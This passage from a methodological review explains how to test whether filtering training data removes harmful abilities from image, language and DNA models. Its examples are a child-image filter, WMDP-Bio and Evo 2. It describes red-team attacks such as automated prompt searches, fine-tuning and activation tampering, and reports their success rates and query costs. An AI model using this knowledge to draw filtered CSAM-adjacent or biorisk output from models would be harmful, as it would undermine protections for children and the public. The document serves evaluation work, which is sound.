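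The models did not receive the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. This simplifies the comparison, but the results don't cover products whose later training data might reintroduce the filtered subject.

### Whether the unfiltered model is good enough

The unfiltered language model answered about 50% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46%, so a model could reach 50% with very little knowledge of biology. They therefore also used two stricter tests. The first left out every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together.

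Guessing gives 25% on both tests. On the first, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%. On the second, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filter reduced the model to guessing. This result is clear, but the unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance, and the same filter might not reduce a model that knows far more to guessing.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) show in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* how a weak baseline can hide a filter's effect. They trained protein language models, which learn by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data. They did this at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and trained every model for the same number of steps and tokens.

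In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and the researchers calculated how well the rankings correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size (8 million weights) to the largest (3 billion), the average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. The filtered model was 0.124 behind at the largest size, so the two must have been almost level at the smallest. Someone who tested only the smallest pair would have reported that the filter had no effect, but at that size even the unfiltered model had little ability for the filter to remove.

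In that study, filtering had more effect on larger models, whereas Creţu and colleagues expect it to have less effect with larger datasets, because a detector misses more images in them. The two claims are compatible because Maiwald and colleagues enlarged the model but kept the dataset the same. They also removed proteins according to labels in a database, which probably missed few. Anyone who extrapolates from a small matched pair to a commercial model should therefore say whether the model, the dataset or both are growing. Training matched pairs at several sizes would show the trend and still take much less compute than training one full-size pair.

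### Chance differences between training runs

Creţu and colleagues trained three unfiltered models on CC3M and four on LAION-Face, but only one model on each dataset with the main filter. They used the repeated runs to see how much CMMD, a measure of image quality, varied by chance. CMMD compares a set of generated images with real images that match the same captions, and a lower score means the two sets are more alike.

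A significance test can detect only large differences if the filtered model is trained just once. With three unfiltered runs and one filtered run, an ordinary test at the 5% level detects a difference only if it is about five times the standard deviation between runs. With three runs of each, about 2.3 standard deviations would be enough. For instance, the filtered CC3M model scored 1.859 on a set of photographs with faces, while the unfiltered models averaged 1.809 with a standard deviation of 0.015. The filtered model was more than three standard deviations worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Training two more filtered models would have made the test much more sensitive, though each would have taken another five days.

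The statistical analysis of the human ratings adjusts for differences between raters and for the style and quality of the images, but not for differences between training runs. A statistically significant difference would therefore probably appear again in new images from the same models, but it might not appear in a new pair of models trained from different starting weights.

This hardly affects the main findings, because the children looked about seven years older on both datasets, and chance is unlikely to have produced the same large shift twice. It matters more for smaller effects that appear on only one dataset. The best remedy would be to train several matched pairs, each from different starting weights, and measure how much the difference within a pair varies. Developers of large language models can rarely afford to do this at full size, but they could repeat the experiment with smaller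 models. O'Brien and colleagues report only one model for each combination of filters.

### Components trained on unfiltered data

In the child-filtering study, only the drawing network learned from filtered data. The text encoder and the autoencoder came ready-made from Stable Diffusion 1.x.

These ready-made parts could help a filtered model draw children. The text encoder, CLIP, was trained on pictures and captions, so it probably produces similar numbers for different words that mean "child". A drawing network trained on a few images that the filter missed, with one of those words in their captions, may then respond to the other words as well. The autoencoder, which turns the network's compressed output into a detailed picture, may already be good at restoring children's faces.

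Both models in a pair use the same ready-made parts, so the comparison between them is fair. But it measures only the effect of filtering one component's training data. Filtering the training data for every component might have worked better, because the text encoder mattered so much in the Sprigatito experiment. Most developers also use ready-made parts, so the results are relevant to the models they release.

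Testers could train four models instead of two to measure how much the encoder contributes. The table gives invented success rates for a picture of a dog wearing sunglasses.

| | Drawing network trained with dogs | Drawing network trained without dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder trained with dogs | 75% | 25% |
| Text encoder trained without dogs | 70% | 5% |

In this example, filtering the encoder's data makes little difference on its own, but it reduces the success rate from 25% to 5% when the drawing network has also never seen dogs. A developer who compared only the two models in the top row would underestimate the effect of complete filtering. But a text encoder needs a large dataset of its own, and a small encoder trained for the test might represent prompts poorly, so the testers would have to check that the model with both parts unfiltered still produced the proxy.

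O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training their whole language model from scratch.

### Evo 2, a filtered model without a twin

Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Outside researchers have tested the model, but they have no version trained with those genomes for comparison.

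Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the version with 7 billion weights. Its predictions of how mutations affect human viruses had an average correlation of 0.034 with laboratory results. People had taken this low score as evidence that the model had little knowledge of the subject. Wei and colleagues then used several thousand mutations with known effects to fit a simple formula that predicts those effects from the numbers inside the model, and the correlation rose to about 0.16. With a similar method, they predicted how deadly influenza strains are to mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46. They concluded that the model had probably picked up harmful knowledge despite the filter.

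They compared Evo 2 with two other models instead of an unfiltered twin. One was ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data, and it did about as well on the mutations. But ESM 2 reads proteins instead of DNA, has a different design and needs a different scoring method, so its score doesn't show how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. An unfiltered Evo 2 might also have reached 0.16, which would mean the filter had no effect on what this method can extract, or it might have reached 0.5, which would mean the filter removed most of the ability.

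The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with the same number and width of layers as Evo 2, but not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 53% better on the mutations and 77% better on the influenza strains. This suggests that learning from DNA helps a model make such predictions. It could help even if the filter had removed every targeted virus, since some of what a model learns from other genomes presumably applies to viruses too.

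The low initial score of 0.034 is just as hard to interpret. A DNA model might be bad at this task with or without the filter, so the developers can't use the score as proof that filtering worked. For the same reason, critics can't use the later score of 0.16, or the improvement that Wei and colleagues got by fine-tuning, as proof that it failed. Maiwald and colleagues note, about another team's fine-tuning of Evo 2, that nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the filter.

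The tests do support the claim that someone with the released model's weights can get predictions of this quality from it. That is what matters when deciding whether the model is dangerous, and establishing it doesn't require a matched model trained without the filter. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and don't claim that Evo 2 is a real-world threat at present.

Only a model's developers are likely to have the data and computing power to train an unfiltered version of the same size, and publishing it would release the ability they were trying to remove. They could keep it private and let approved testers query both models. O'Brien and colleagues were able to publish their unfiltered model because it is weaker than open-weight models that people could already download.

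### What else the filter removed

Testers can also use matched models to measure how a filter affects harmless requests. Creţu and colleagues began with CMMD, using four sets of captions. On LAION-Face, all four scores changed by less than 1%. On CC3M, all four worsened by 1% to 5%, and two of the changes were statistically significant.

They then tested three subjects that often appear with children. They gave each model the single word "mother", "woman" or "playground" 50 times and had people rate the pictures. They repeated this with models trained on data from a second filter that wrongly flagged fewer images but missed slightly more children. The table shows changes relative to the unfiltered model, with asterisks marking statistically significant ones. Confidence is on a seven-point scale, and the odds are of a picture looking like artwork or a doll instead of a photograph of a person.

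| Change | CC3M, main filter | CC3M, fewer false positives | LAION-Face, main filter | LAION-Face, fewer false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of "mother", in years | +12.5* | +13.6* | +8.8* | +2.9 |
| Confidence that "playground" shows a playground | −0.4 | −0.9* | −2.3* | −1.8* |
| Odds that "mother" is not a photograph | × 2.4 | × 3.6* | × 3.7* | × 3.4* |
| Odds that "woman" is not a photograph | × 0.9 | × 0.9 | × 2.2* | × 0.6 |

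The playground result shows that a model can get much worse at one concept while its average score barely changes. On LAION-Face, raters' confidence fell by more than a third of the scale, while CMMD hardly moved. If 20 captions out of 5,000 mention a playground, a model could fail on all of them without much effect on its overall score. Creţu and colleagues suspect that the filter removed most of LAION-Face's playgrounds, because every image in that dataset contains a face and the people in playgrounds are usually children. More than half of CC3M's images contain no people, so enough images of empty playgrounds probably remained for the model to learn from.

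On CC3M, filtering improved one result by making "mother" prompts more likely to produce an adult woman, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers contained fewer children and were easier to learn from. But the women looked older, which could happen if younger mothers appear with their children more often than older mothers do. For example, a dataset with 600 pictures of mothers aged 32 and 400 of mothers aged 62 has an average age of 44. If the filter removes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, 120 younger and 320 older mothers remain, and the average rises to almost 54.

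A dataset a hundred times larger would show the same shift, because the proportions would be the same. Creţu and colleagues therefore expect larger datasets to make it easier to generate playgrounds and other subjects related to children, but not to correct how the model depicts them.

Creţu and colleagues used the second filter to test whether these effects came from false positives or from removing images of children at all. On LAION-Face, two of the effects disappeared. "Mother" no longer looked significantly older, and "woman" no longer looked less like a photograph, so false positives probably caused part of the problem there. On CC3M, the mothers looked just as old as before, and the playground pictures became significantly worse than the unfiltered model's, which they had not been with the main filter. This is a strange result for a filter that makes fewer mistakes, and it may well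 be chance, since there was only one training run for each filter. Creţu and colleagues conclude that both filters have unintended effects.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. They used four standard tests:

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions on 57 subjects | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
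| LAMBADA, the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag, plausible continuations | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Average | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The strong filter lowered the average by half a point. The largest drop was on MMLU, which includes some biology and medicine, so part of that drop may be intended. The weak filter's apparent improvement comes entirely from LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage. Removing biology shouldn't raise that score by seven points. The replacement documents may have helped, or the gain may be due to chance. Either way, scores can move by several points for reasons other than the loss of the filtered subject, so a half-point drop is hard to interpret.

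These results don't contradict the image study, which also found little change in its averages. O'Brien and colleagues did not report a test as narrow as "playground". For a biology filter, such a test might be a set of questions about vaccination, food poisoning or farm animal diseases. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much text may have unpredictable effects that standard tests don't capture.

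Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that a filter did no harm, since a small or noisy test will often miss a real loss. Maiwald and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any change larger than a margin the testers are willing to ignore. They set the margin at 0.02 on their measure of prediction error for non-viral proteins. The filtered models' error changed by no more than 0.008, and the test ruled out a change larger than the margin. The result is an average over 3,000 proteins, so error could have risen more for a few kinds of protein.

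Testers can find likely side effects before training. For each common word in the captions, they can calculate the share of its images that the filter removed, then test the models on the words that lost the largest share and on some that lost an average share. In a text dataset, they can do the same by subject. Testers would miss some changes this way. Creţu and colleagues noticed that the filtered models drew more mothers with head coverings, though they did not measure this, and counting the removed images of playgrounds and mothers would not have predicted it. To catch such changes, someone has to compare pictures from both models side by side, which is easier when the models share their starting weights and noise.

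## Deciding which outputs count as a success

Someone has to apply the labelling function to the outputs of both matched models. Raters can reach quite different success rates for the same pictures, because one may think a person is 16 and another may think the person is 20. In a knowledge test, testers can mark answers against a key, but a model may pick the right answer without knowing the subject.

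### Human raters and automatic graders

Human raters are the obvious stand-ins for attackers, who are also people. Raters can interpret odd pictures and say how sure they are, but they are slow, they disagree, and someone has to look at every image. A program can label a million images cheaply by the same rule, but it also repeats the same mistakes, so adding more images doesn't average them out.

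How well an automatic grader agrees with people depends on the grader and the question. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four automatic graders with expert labels on 2,400 outputs from image models. Agreement, again measured by kappa, ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. A reference answer helps a lot. In *BabyVision* (2026), the grader received a correct solution with each picture and agreed with human annotators on 269 of 280 outputs. A grader judging whether an invented person looks under 18 can't be given a reference answer, because none exists.

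A grader can also misjudge the feature that matters even if it does well overall. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that automatic ratings of how well a picture fits its prompt agreed with human ratings about as closely as people agreed with each other, but that the graders were too lenient about visual defects. According to *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), models that matched people's overall ratings were far worse than people at noticing incorrect anatomy. If an attack succeeds only when the picture is realistic, graders like these would count some failures as successes.

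Testers also have to choose a measure that isolates the filtered concept. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) treated 869 of the 1,000 object classes in a standard image collection as forbidden and used a classifier to check whether a model had drawn the forbidden object. They rejected a score for how well a picture fits the whole prompt, because the background affects that score too. In one comparison, a model trained without the forbidden classes drew the requested object 2% of the time, compared with 67% for a model trained on everything. The two models scored 0.49 and 0.74 on a measure of picture quality, so a tester who used only that measure would have greatly underestimated the filter's effect.

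Automatic graders are least reliable when somebody is searching for outputs that satisfy them. Creţu and colleagues used a program to search for prompts, and it returned only pictures that a question-answering model had approved. Human raters then judged the same pictures. The reported query costs imply that only 28% to 31% of their ratings counted as successes on CC3M, and 35% to 39% on LAION-Face.

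That grader was also the question-answering model that had helped to filter the training data. The filtered image models learned about children mainly from pictures that the filter had missed, so they may tend to draw children that the grader also fails to recognise. The search may therefore have discarded some successful pictures before any person saw them. Testers can reduce this risk by grading with a program unrelated to the filter.

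Anyone who uses an automatic grader should check it against people on outputs from both matched models, since the filtered model's pictures are usually more ambiguous. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which three people reviewed each of 320 pairs of outputs in random order, without knowing which output the researchers had altered. The grader's kappa with the majority view was 0.62. Kappa isn't enough for a filter test because it combines missed successes with wrongly accepted failures, and when real successes are rare, a few wrong acceptances can outnumber them.

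### How the child-filtering study used raters

Creţu and colleagues recruited 1,135 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person saw 12 images, and each image received about five ratings on average, and at least three. The raters knew only that they were annotating images, and learned at the end that some might have come from AI.

The main question for raters was how confident they were that an image showed a child wearing glasses. They answered on a seven-point scale from −3 (very confident that it did not) to 3 (very confident that it did). The team adapted the scale from earlier research on how well forensic examiners recognise faces, where answers are also often uncertain. To calculate success rates, the team counted ratings of 1 ("slightly confident") or higher as successes.

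All 12 images came from one experiment, meaning one combination of model and attack on one dataset. This design prevents a clear picture of a child from appearing next to a doubtful one, which could lead a rater to mark the doubtful one down. But different people judged the filtered and unfiltered models. The team ran the experiments one after another, so if one group of recruits happened to be stricter, the difference would look like an effect of the filter. An experiment with 100 images needed only about 40 raters, few enough for this to matter when the measured effect is small.

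To decide how many images to generate, three members of the team first labelled a small set to get a rough success rate. They then simulated the study by inventing many sets of ratings that contained a real effect, running the planned analysis on each, and counting how often it detected the effect. The team found that 100 images with three ratings each would be enough to detect small-to-medium effects in every experiment but one. That experiment, which used the filtered model with handwritten prompts, needed 900 images, one for each prompt. The two datasets had 2,400 images in total.

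### Reading the regression

The researchers analysed the ratings with a mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the rating while holding the others fixed. The factors were the experiment, the image's style, and how creepy, realistic and well made the raters found the image. The "mixed-effects" part accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others whatever they look at.

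For the filtered CC3M model with handwritten prompts, the coefficient was −2.38 (standard error 0.16, 95% range roughly −2.7 to −2.1). This means that equally generous raters, looking at images of the same style and quality, would on average be 2.38 points less confident that a picture shows a child in glasses if it came from the filtered model rather than the unfiltered one. That is a large shift on a scale that spans six points. It takes a typical rating from about 1.4, a little above "slightly confident" that the picture shows a child in glasses, to about −1, "slightly confident" that it doesn't. On LAION-Face, ratings fell by 2.06 points.

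Holding quality fixed helps show whether the filter affected children in particular, but it can understate the filter's practical effect, because attackers don't adjust for quality. If a filter made every picture of a child blurry, for example, the regression could attribute part of the damage to poor quality. This hardly matters in the child-filtering study, where a one-point change in perceived quality moved confidence by less than 0.03 points.

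A more serious question is how the analysis treats several ratings of the same image. If a picture clearly shows a child, all five raters will probably agree, and the last four add little. Suppose that ratings of the same image have a correlation of 0.5. Then 500 ratings of 100 images are worth only about

$$\frac{500}{1 + (5 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 167$$

independent ratings for estimating an average. Creţu and colleagues describe an adjustment for raters but none for images, so their standard errors may be too small. The drop of 2.38 points would remain significant even if its standard error were three times as large. A much smaller difference, the 0.42 points between the fine-tuned LAION-Face model and the unfiltered one, would stop being significant if its standard error grew by only about an eighth. On the other hand, the team used the same prompts and starting noise for several of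 the experiments. An analysis that compared the images pair by pair might have been more precise.

### Averages and cut-offs

Creţu and colleagues calculated the success rate by averaging all the ratings in an experiment, without first deciding whether each image was a success. Their rate is the chance that a randomly chosen rater accepts a randomly chosen image, so a few clear successes can produce the same rate as many doubtful ones.

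Suppose that five people rate each of ten pictures, and 15 of the 50 ratings are positive. All five raters might accept the same three pictures and reject the rest, or five pictures might get one positive rating each and the other five get two each. Counting each rating separately gives a success rate of 30% in both cases. Requiring a majority for each picture gives 30% in the first case and 0% in the second, while requiring only one positive rating gives 30% and 100%.

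The choice among these rules depends on the purpose of the test. An average suits a claim about attackers whose standards vary as much as the raters' do. A majority rule suits a claim about recognisable pictures. Counting every image that at least one rater accepted suits a developer who wants to rule out even doubtful ones. Testers can calculate all three results from the same ratings, and a large gap between them would show that much of the measured success comes from ambiguous images.

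Moving the cut-off on the confidence scale can matter just as much. The table uses invented ratings for pictures of a dog wearing sunglasses.

| Lowest rating that counts as a success | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Filtered rate as a share of unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slightly confident) | 80% | 40% | 1/2 |
| 2 | 70% | 14% | 1/5 |
| 3 (very confident) | 50% | 5% | 1/10 |

The filtered model in this example still draws dogs, but raters are seldom sure about them. The filter halves the success rate or cuts it to a tenth, depending only on how confident raters must be for an output to count as a success. In a safety test, "slightly confident" is a sensible main cut-off because it counts doubtful cases against the filter. Testers should choose the cut-off before they see any ratings, and publish the full distribution so that readers can apply a stricter one.

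### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

A labelling function that checks only whether an image shows a child counts a picture of a 7-year-old in glasses and a picture of a 15-year-old in glasses as the same success. Creţu and colleagues also asked raters to estimate the age of the youngest person in each image. The table gives the average estimate for images that counted as successes.

| Model and attack | CC3M | LAION-Face |
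|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, handwritten prompts | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Filtered, handwritten prompts | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |
| Filtered, automated prompt search | 14.6 years | 13.9 years |
| Filtered and fine-tuned, handwritten prompts | 11.3 years | 9.9 years |

In a regression that adjusted for raters, style and quality, the estimated gap between the filtered and unfiltered models with handwritten prompts was 7.9 years on CC3M and 7.3 years on LAION-Face. The gap was about 6.5 years on both datasets with the automated search, and about three years after fine-tuning.

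The true shift was probably larger, because these averages leave out pictures that raters took for adults. Suppose a filtered model, asked four times for a picture of a child, produces people who look 13, 16, 20 and 25. Only the first two count as successes, so the reported average is 14.5 instead of 18.5.

The shift in age may make a model less useful to some offenders. Creţu and colleagues cite research suggesting that perpetrators differ in the ages they look for, and they note that some US states punish material showing younger children more severely. But a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM. A developer could fairly report the change in age as a partial effect of the filter, but it doesn't justify leaving those images out of the success rate.

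Filtering sometimes made more of the images stylised too, meaning they looked like artwork or a doll. On CC3M, the odds that a successful image was stylised were about five times as high for the fine-tuned filtered model as for the unfiltered one. For example, if 10% of the unfiltered model's successes were stylised, about 36% of the filtered model's would be. On LAION-Face, filtering had no clear effect on style overall, but it multiplied the odds by about 2.6 when the prompt asked for a photorealistic image.

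The style results are less certain than the age results. The researchers estimated 30 coefficients and three looked significant, but one or two probably would by chance. Only the one for photorealistic prompts on LAION-Face is certain to survive a correction for the number of tests. It is also unclear whether stylised pictures are a lesser success. They would be for an attacker who wants a photograph, but Creţu and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that some perpetrators may prefer fictional images because they expect fewer legal consequences.

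### Right answers without the knowledge

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a model can guess the right one from how the options are written. For example, a question about cricket might offer "a racket", "a club", "a hoop" and "a flat-fronted bat, traditionally made of willow". A model that has never read about cricket could choose the last one because it is longer and more detailed than the others.

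Now suppose the options are "bowled", "caught", "stumped" and "offside". A model that knows cricket could work out that the question probably asks which of these is not a way of getting out. It would also find the answer without reading the question, but only because it knows the game. The method in *BenchMarker* (2026) is meant to separate the two cases by having language models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The researchers treat the question as flawed only if the models pick the right answer but guess the wrong question.

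O'Brien and colleagues used a simpler rule to remove shortcuts from WMDP-Bio. They set aside every question that all three language models answered correctly from the options alone. Each model scored between 50% and 55% this way, about twice what guessing would give, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Random guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions. The researchers called the remaining 868 questions the robust subset.

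| Model | All questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The scores on the robust questions differ by less than a point from those that O'Brien and colleagues give in their main results.

The guessable questions evidently inflate the scores. But the strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the robust questions. If models answered the guessable questions only by picking the longest or oddest option, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference. Many of these questions therefore probably do test biology, just as the "offside" question tests cricket, and the rule discarded them along with the flawed ones.

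The columns are easier to compare after subtracting the 25% that guessing would give. The strong filter then removed 46% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the full test, 50% on the guessable questions and 47% on the robust ones. Leaving out the guessable questions lowered every score but hardly changed the strong filter's estimated effect. It changed the weak filter's more, from a 42% reduction on the full test to 51% on the robust questions. The strong filter looks slightly better than the weak one on the full test and slightly worse on the robust questions, though the latter difference is about seven questions.

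Their other strict test was a fill-in format, which compares the probabilities of the four answers without showing the model all four together. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, which would put long answers at a disadvantage, so the researchers corrected for length. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, which left 1,076.

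In this format the weakly filtered model scored 26.8%, and the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. But on the robust multiple-choice questions, the strongly filtered model still scored about ten points above guessing. It may have been using clues in the options that the three other models had missed. It may also have had weak knowledge, enough to reject a bad option when it could compare all four but not enough to make the right answer the most probable text.

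One of the attacks supports the first explanation. When O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the filtered models' internal activity to draw out hidden knowledge, the multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but the fill-in scores did not. They suspect the attack made the models better at multiple-choice tests in general. The fill-in format is also closer to real misuse, since an attacker doesn't normally have four answers to choose from. But it is still easier than writing the answer unaided, because one of the four texts is always correct.

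A filtered model might also score badly because it was trained on too few multiple-choice questions. A filter that removes biology quizzes removes examples of the format along with the facts. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice examples from other subjects, after removing any that contained terms from their blocklist. Scores on the robust questions rose from 43.6% to 45.6% for the unfiltered model and from 33.9% to 35.8% for the weakly filtered one. The gap stayed at just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

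The check was worth making because the same training raised both models' scores by 8 to 10 points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word. The researchers think it made little difference on WMDP-Bio because the last phase of the original training had already included millions of documents with instructions and quiz questions. They ran the check only with the weak filter. The strong filter removed almost twice as many documents from that last phase, and they did not test how this affected the model's familiarity with the format.

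## Counting the queries an attacker needs

Once raters have judged a model's pictures, testers can use the success rate of a single attempt to calculate how many attempts an attacker needs. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to decide which attempts to count and how far the result applies to attackers who choose better prompts than the testers did.

### From a success rate to a query count

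Let $r$ be the probability that one query produces the target output. If the queries are independent, an attacker fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-r)^n$, and so succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

The query cost $Q_\alpha$ is the smallest $n$ that brings this probability up to $\alpha$. Taking logarithms gives

$$Q_\alpha = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)} \right\rceil,$$

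where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If $r = 0.5$, the chance of having failed every time is 6.3% after four queries and 3.1% after five, so $Q_{0.95} = 5$. When $r$ is small, $Q_{0.95}$ is close to $3/r$, so an output that appears once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 queries.

The choice of $\alpha$ noticeably changes the number of queries. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker needs 69 queries for a 50% chance of succeeding, 299 for a 95% chance and 459 for a 99% chance. A developer who quotes only the 99% figure makes the attack sound harder than most attackers would find it.

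### Results for direct misuse

Creţu and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.95 for both their handwritten prompts and their automated search. The paper reports the query counts, and we can use the formula to work out the range of success rates that would produce them. For example, if 12 queries are enough and 11 are not, $r$ must lie between $1 - 0.05^{1/12} = 0.221$ and $1 - 0.05^{1/11} = 0.238$.

| Dataset | Prompts | $Q_{0.95}$, filtered model | Implied success rate |
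|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Handwritten | 12 | 22% to 24% |
| CC3M | Automated search | 9 | 28% to 31% |
| LAION-Face | Handwritten | 9 | 28% to 31% |
| LAION-Face | Automated search | 7 | 35% to 39% |

The paper shows the unfiltered models' counts only as lines on a graph, but Koltermann reports that filtering added up to about 10 queries. That increase must be for CC3M, because the filtered LAION-Face model needed 9 queries, which is at most 8 more than the unfiltered one. The unfiltered CC3M model therefore needed about two queries. The unfiltered LAION-Face model probably needed about as few, since raters were similarly confident about its pictures.

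Two queries imply a success rate between 78% and 95%. On CC3M, the filter thus cut the rate to between 23% and 31% of its former level, which is a real effect. The rise from 2 to 12 queries can look small if reported as "10 more queries" or large if reported as "six times as many". As in the dog-proxy example, the number of extra queries depends on how hard the picture is to produce as well as on the filter, so testers should report both models' success rates along with the counts.

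The counts also have a margin of error. Raters judged 900 pictures for each dataset with handwritten prompts, which puts the CC3M count between about 11 and 14. They judged only 100 for the automated search, so its CC3M count could be anywhere from 7 to 13. The ranges overlap, so the search's advantage on CC3M could be chance. The same is true of LAION-Face, although an improvement on both datasets is more convincing than on one.

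### What the automated search cost

The counts of 9 and 7 leave out most of the pictures generated during the search. Each search ran for 40 rounds of five pictures, so it generated 200 pictures for each one it returned. An attacker who ran a new search for every attempt would have to generate far more pictures than the 9 or 7 reported.

| Dataset | Prompts | Pictures somebody has to look at | Pictures the model generates |
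|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Handwritten | 12 | 12 |
| CC3M | Automated search | 9 | about 1,800 |
| LAION-Face | Handwritten | 9 | 9 |
| LAION-Face | Automated search | 7 | about 1,400 |

The search needed about 150 times as many generations as the handwritten prompts, but it saved human work. Creţu and colleagues point out that writing prompts by hand takes a large vocabulary and a lot of trial and error, and they expect offenders to automate it. An attacker with little time but a spare computer might prefer the search. Someone who pays for each picture, or who fears that a provider will notice hundreds of similar requests, would do better with the handwritten prompts.

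Whether to count 200 generations for every harmful picture depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who finds a good prompt for an open-weight model can keep using it, because the model never changes, and can share it with others, who then don't have to search. The attacker has to search again if a provider blocks the prompt or updates the model, or if the next picture has to show something different.

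Suppose handwritten prompts for a dog wearing sunglasses succeed 23% of the time, and a search that takes 200 generations finds a prompt that succeeds 50% of the time. At a success rate of $r$, the average number of generations per success is $1/r$, which is 4.3 with the handwritten prompts and 2 with the new one. The new prompt saves about 2.3 generations per successful picture, so the search reduces the total number of generations only for someone who wants more than about 85 successful pictures.

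The child-filtering study doesn't show how often a reused prompt would succeed, because the team took only one picture from each search, and the program had already approved that picture. New pictures from the same prompt would not have gone through that selection, so they might succeed less often than the table implies. To measure this, testers could generate new pictures from each prompt a search finds, using new random noise, and have people rate all of them.

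Testers should also record how many of a search's intermediate pictures show the target. If even 5% did, a run of 200 would contain about ten, and an attacker who checked each picture as it appeared would need well under 200 generations to get the first one.

### Prompts that differ in quality

The formula uses a single success rate, but some prompts work better than others. If half of an attacker's prompts succeed 50% of the time and the other half never do, the average success rate is 25%, but the number of queries needed depends on what the attacker knows.

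- An attacker who picks a new prompt at random for every query succeeds 25% of the time and needs 11 queries for a 95% chance.
- An attacker who already knows one of the good prompts needs 5.
- An attacker who picks one prompt at random and never changes it can't reach 95% with any number of queries, because half of such attackers have a prompt that never works.

The count of 12 in the child-filtering study applies to the first of these attackers, because the team defined its handwritten attack as a random draw from the 900 prompts. The formula is correct for that attack however much the prompts differ, as long as every query draws a new prompt and new noise. But real attackers notice which prompts work. After the first success, an attacker with this set of prompts would reuse the one that worked and need only 5 queries, instead of 11, for a 95% chance of getting the next picture.

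Going through a list without repeating any prompt is also slightly better than drawing at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula. If query $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, at least one of $n$ queries succeeds with probability

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If an attacker has ten prompts, five that each work half the time and five that never work, trying each prompt once succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%. Ten random draws from the same list succeed with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94%, because the draws can repeat useless prompts and miss good ones.

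The team generated one picture per prompt, which is a sensible way to estimate the average success rate but can't show whether a quarter of the prompts nearly always work or all of them work a quarter of the time. An attacker who learned which prompts work best would need only one or two queries in the first case, but would gain nothing in the second. Comparing success rates across types of prompt would give a partial answer without any new pictures.

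Testers who look for the best prompts can be misled by luck. If 900 prompts each had a 23% success rate and testers generated five pictures from each, about ten prompts would succeed at least four times out of five by chance. Testers might then report a success rate of at least 80% for those ten, when the true rate is still 23%. They can avoid this error by choosing the best prompts using one batch of pictures and measuring their success on a second batch.

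Raters also differ, which affects the count in the same way. The study's success rate is an average over raters, so the count describes an attacker whose standards change at random from one picture to the next. Suppose instead that half of attackers accept 40% of the pictures and the other half accept only 6%. The average is still 23%, which gives a count of 12. After 12 queries, nearly all of the lenient attackers have a picture they accept, but only 52% of the strict ones do. A randomly chosen attacker needs 38 queries to have a 95% chance of getting an acceptable picture. Testers can report separate counts for lenient and strict raters if each rater sees enough pictures.

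### When every attempt fails

A good filter should make successes rare, and testers may then see none at all. Suppose they make $n$ independent attempts and all of them fail. The largest success rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which $n$ failures in a row would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05.$$

This is also the equation that defines $Q_{0.95}$. Both use 95%, so $n$ failures show only that $Q_{0.95}$ is at least $n$. After 100 failures, testers can say only that an attacker needs at least 100 queries, and the true number could be 101 or 100 billion.

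Creţu and colleagues had such a result in their test with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character. They tried basic prompts and 20 descriptions of the character, with five pictures from each description, and never got Sprigatito. A hundred failures would put the success rate below 3%. That is weak evidence by itself, since a model with a 1% success rate would still fail 100 times in a row in 37% of tests. The better reason to believe that the model couldn't draw Sprigatito is that the character wasn't in its training data.

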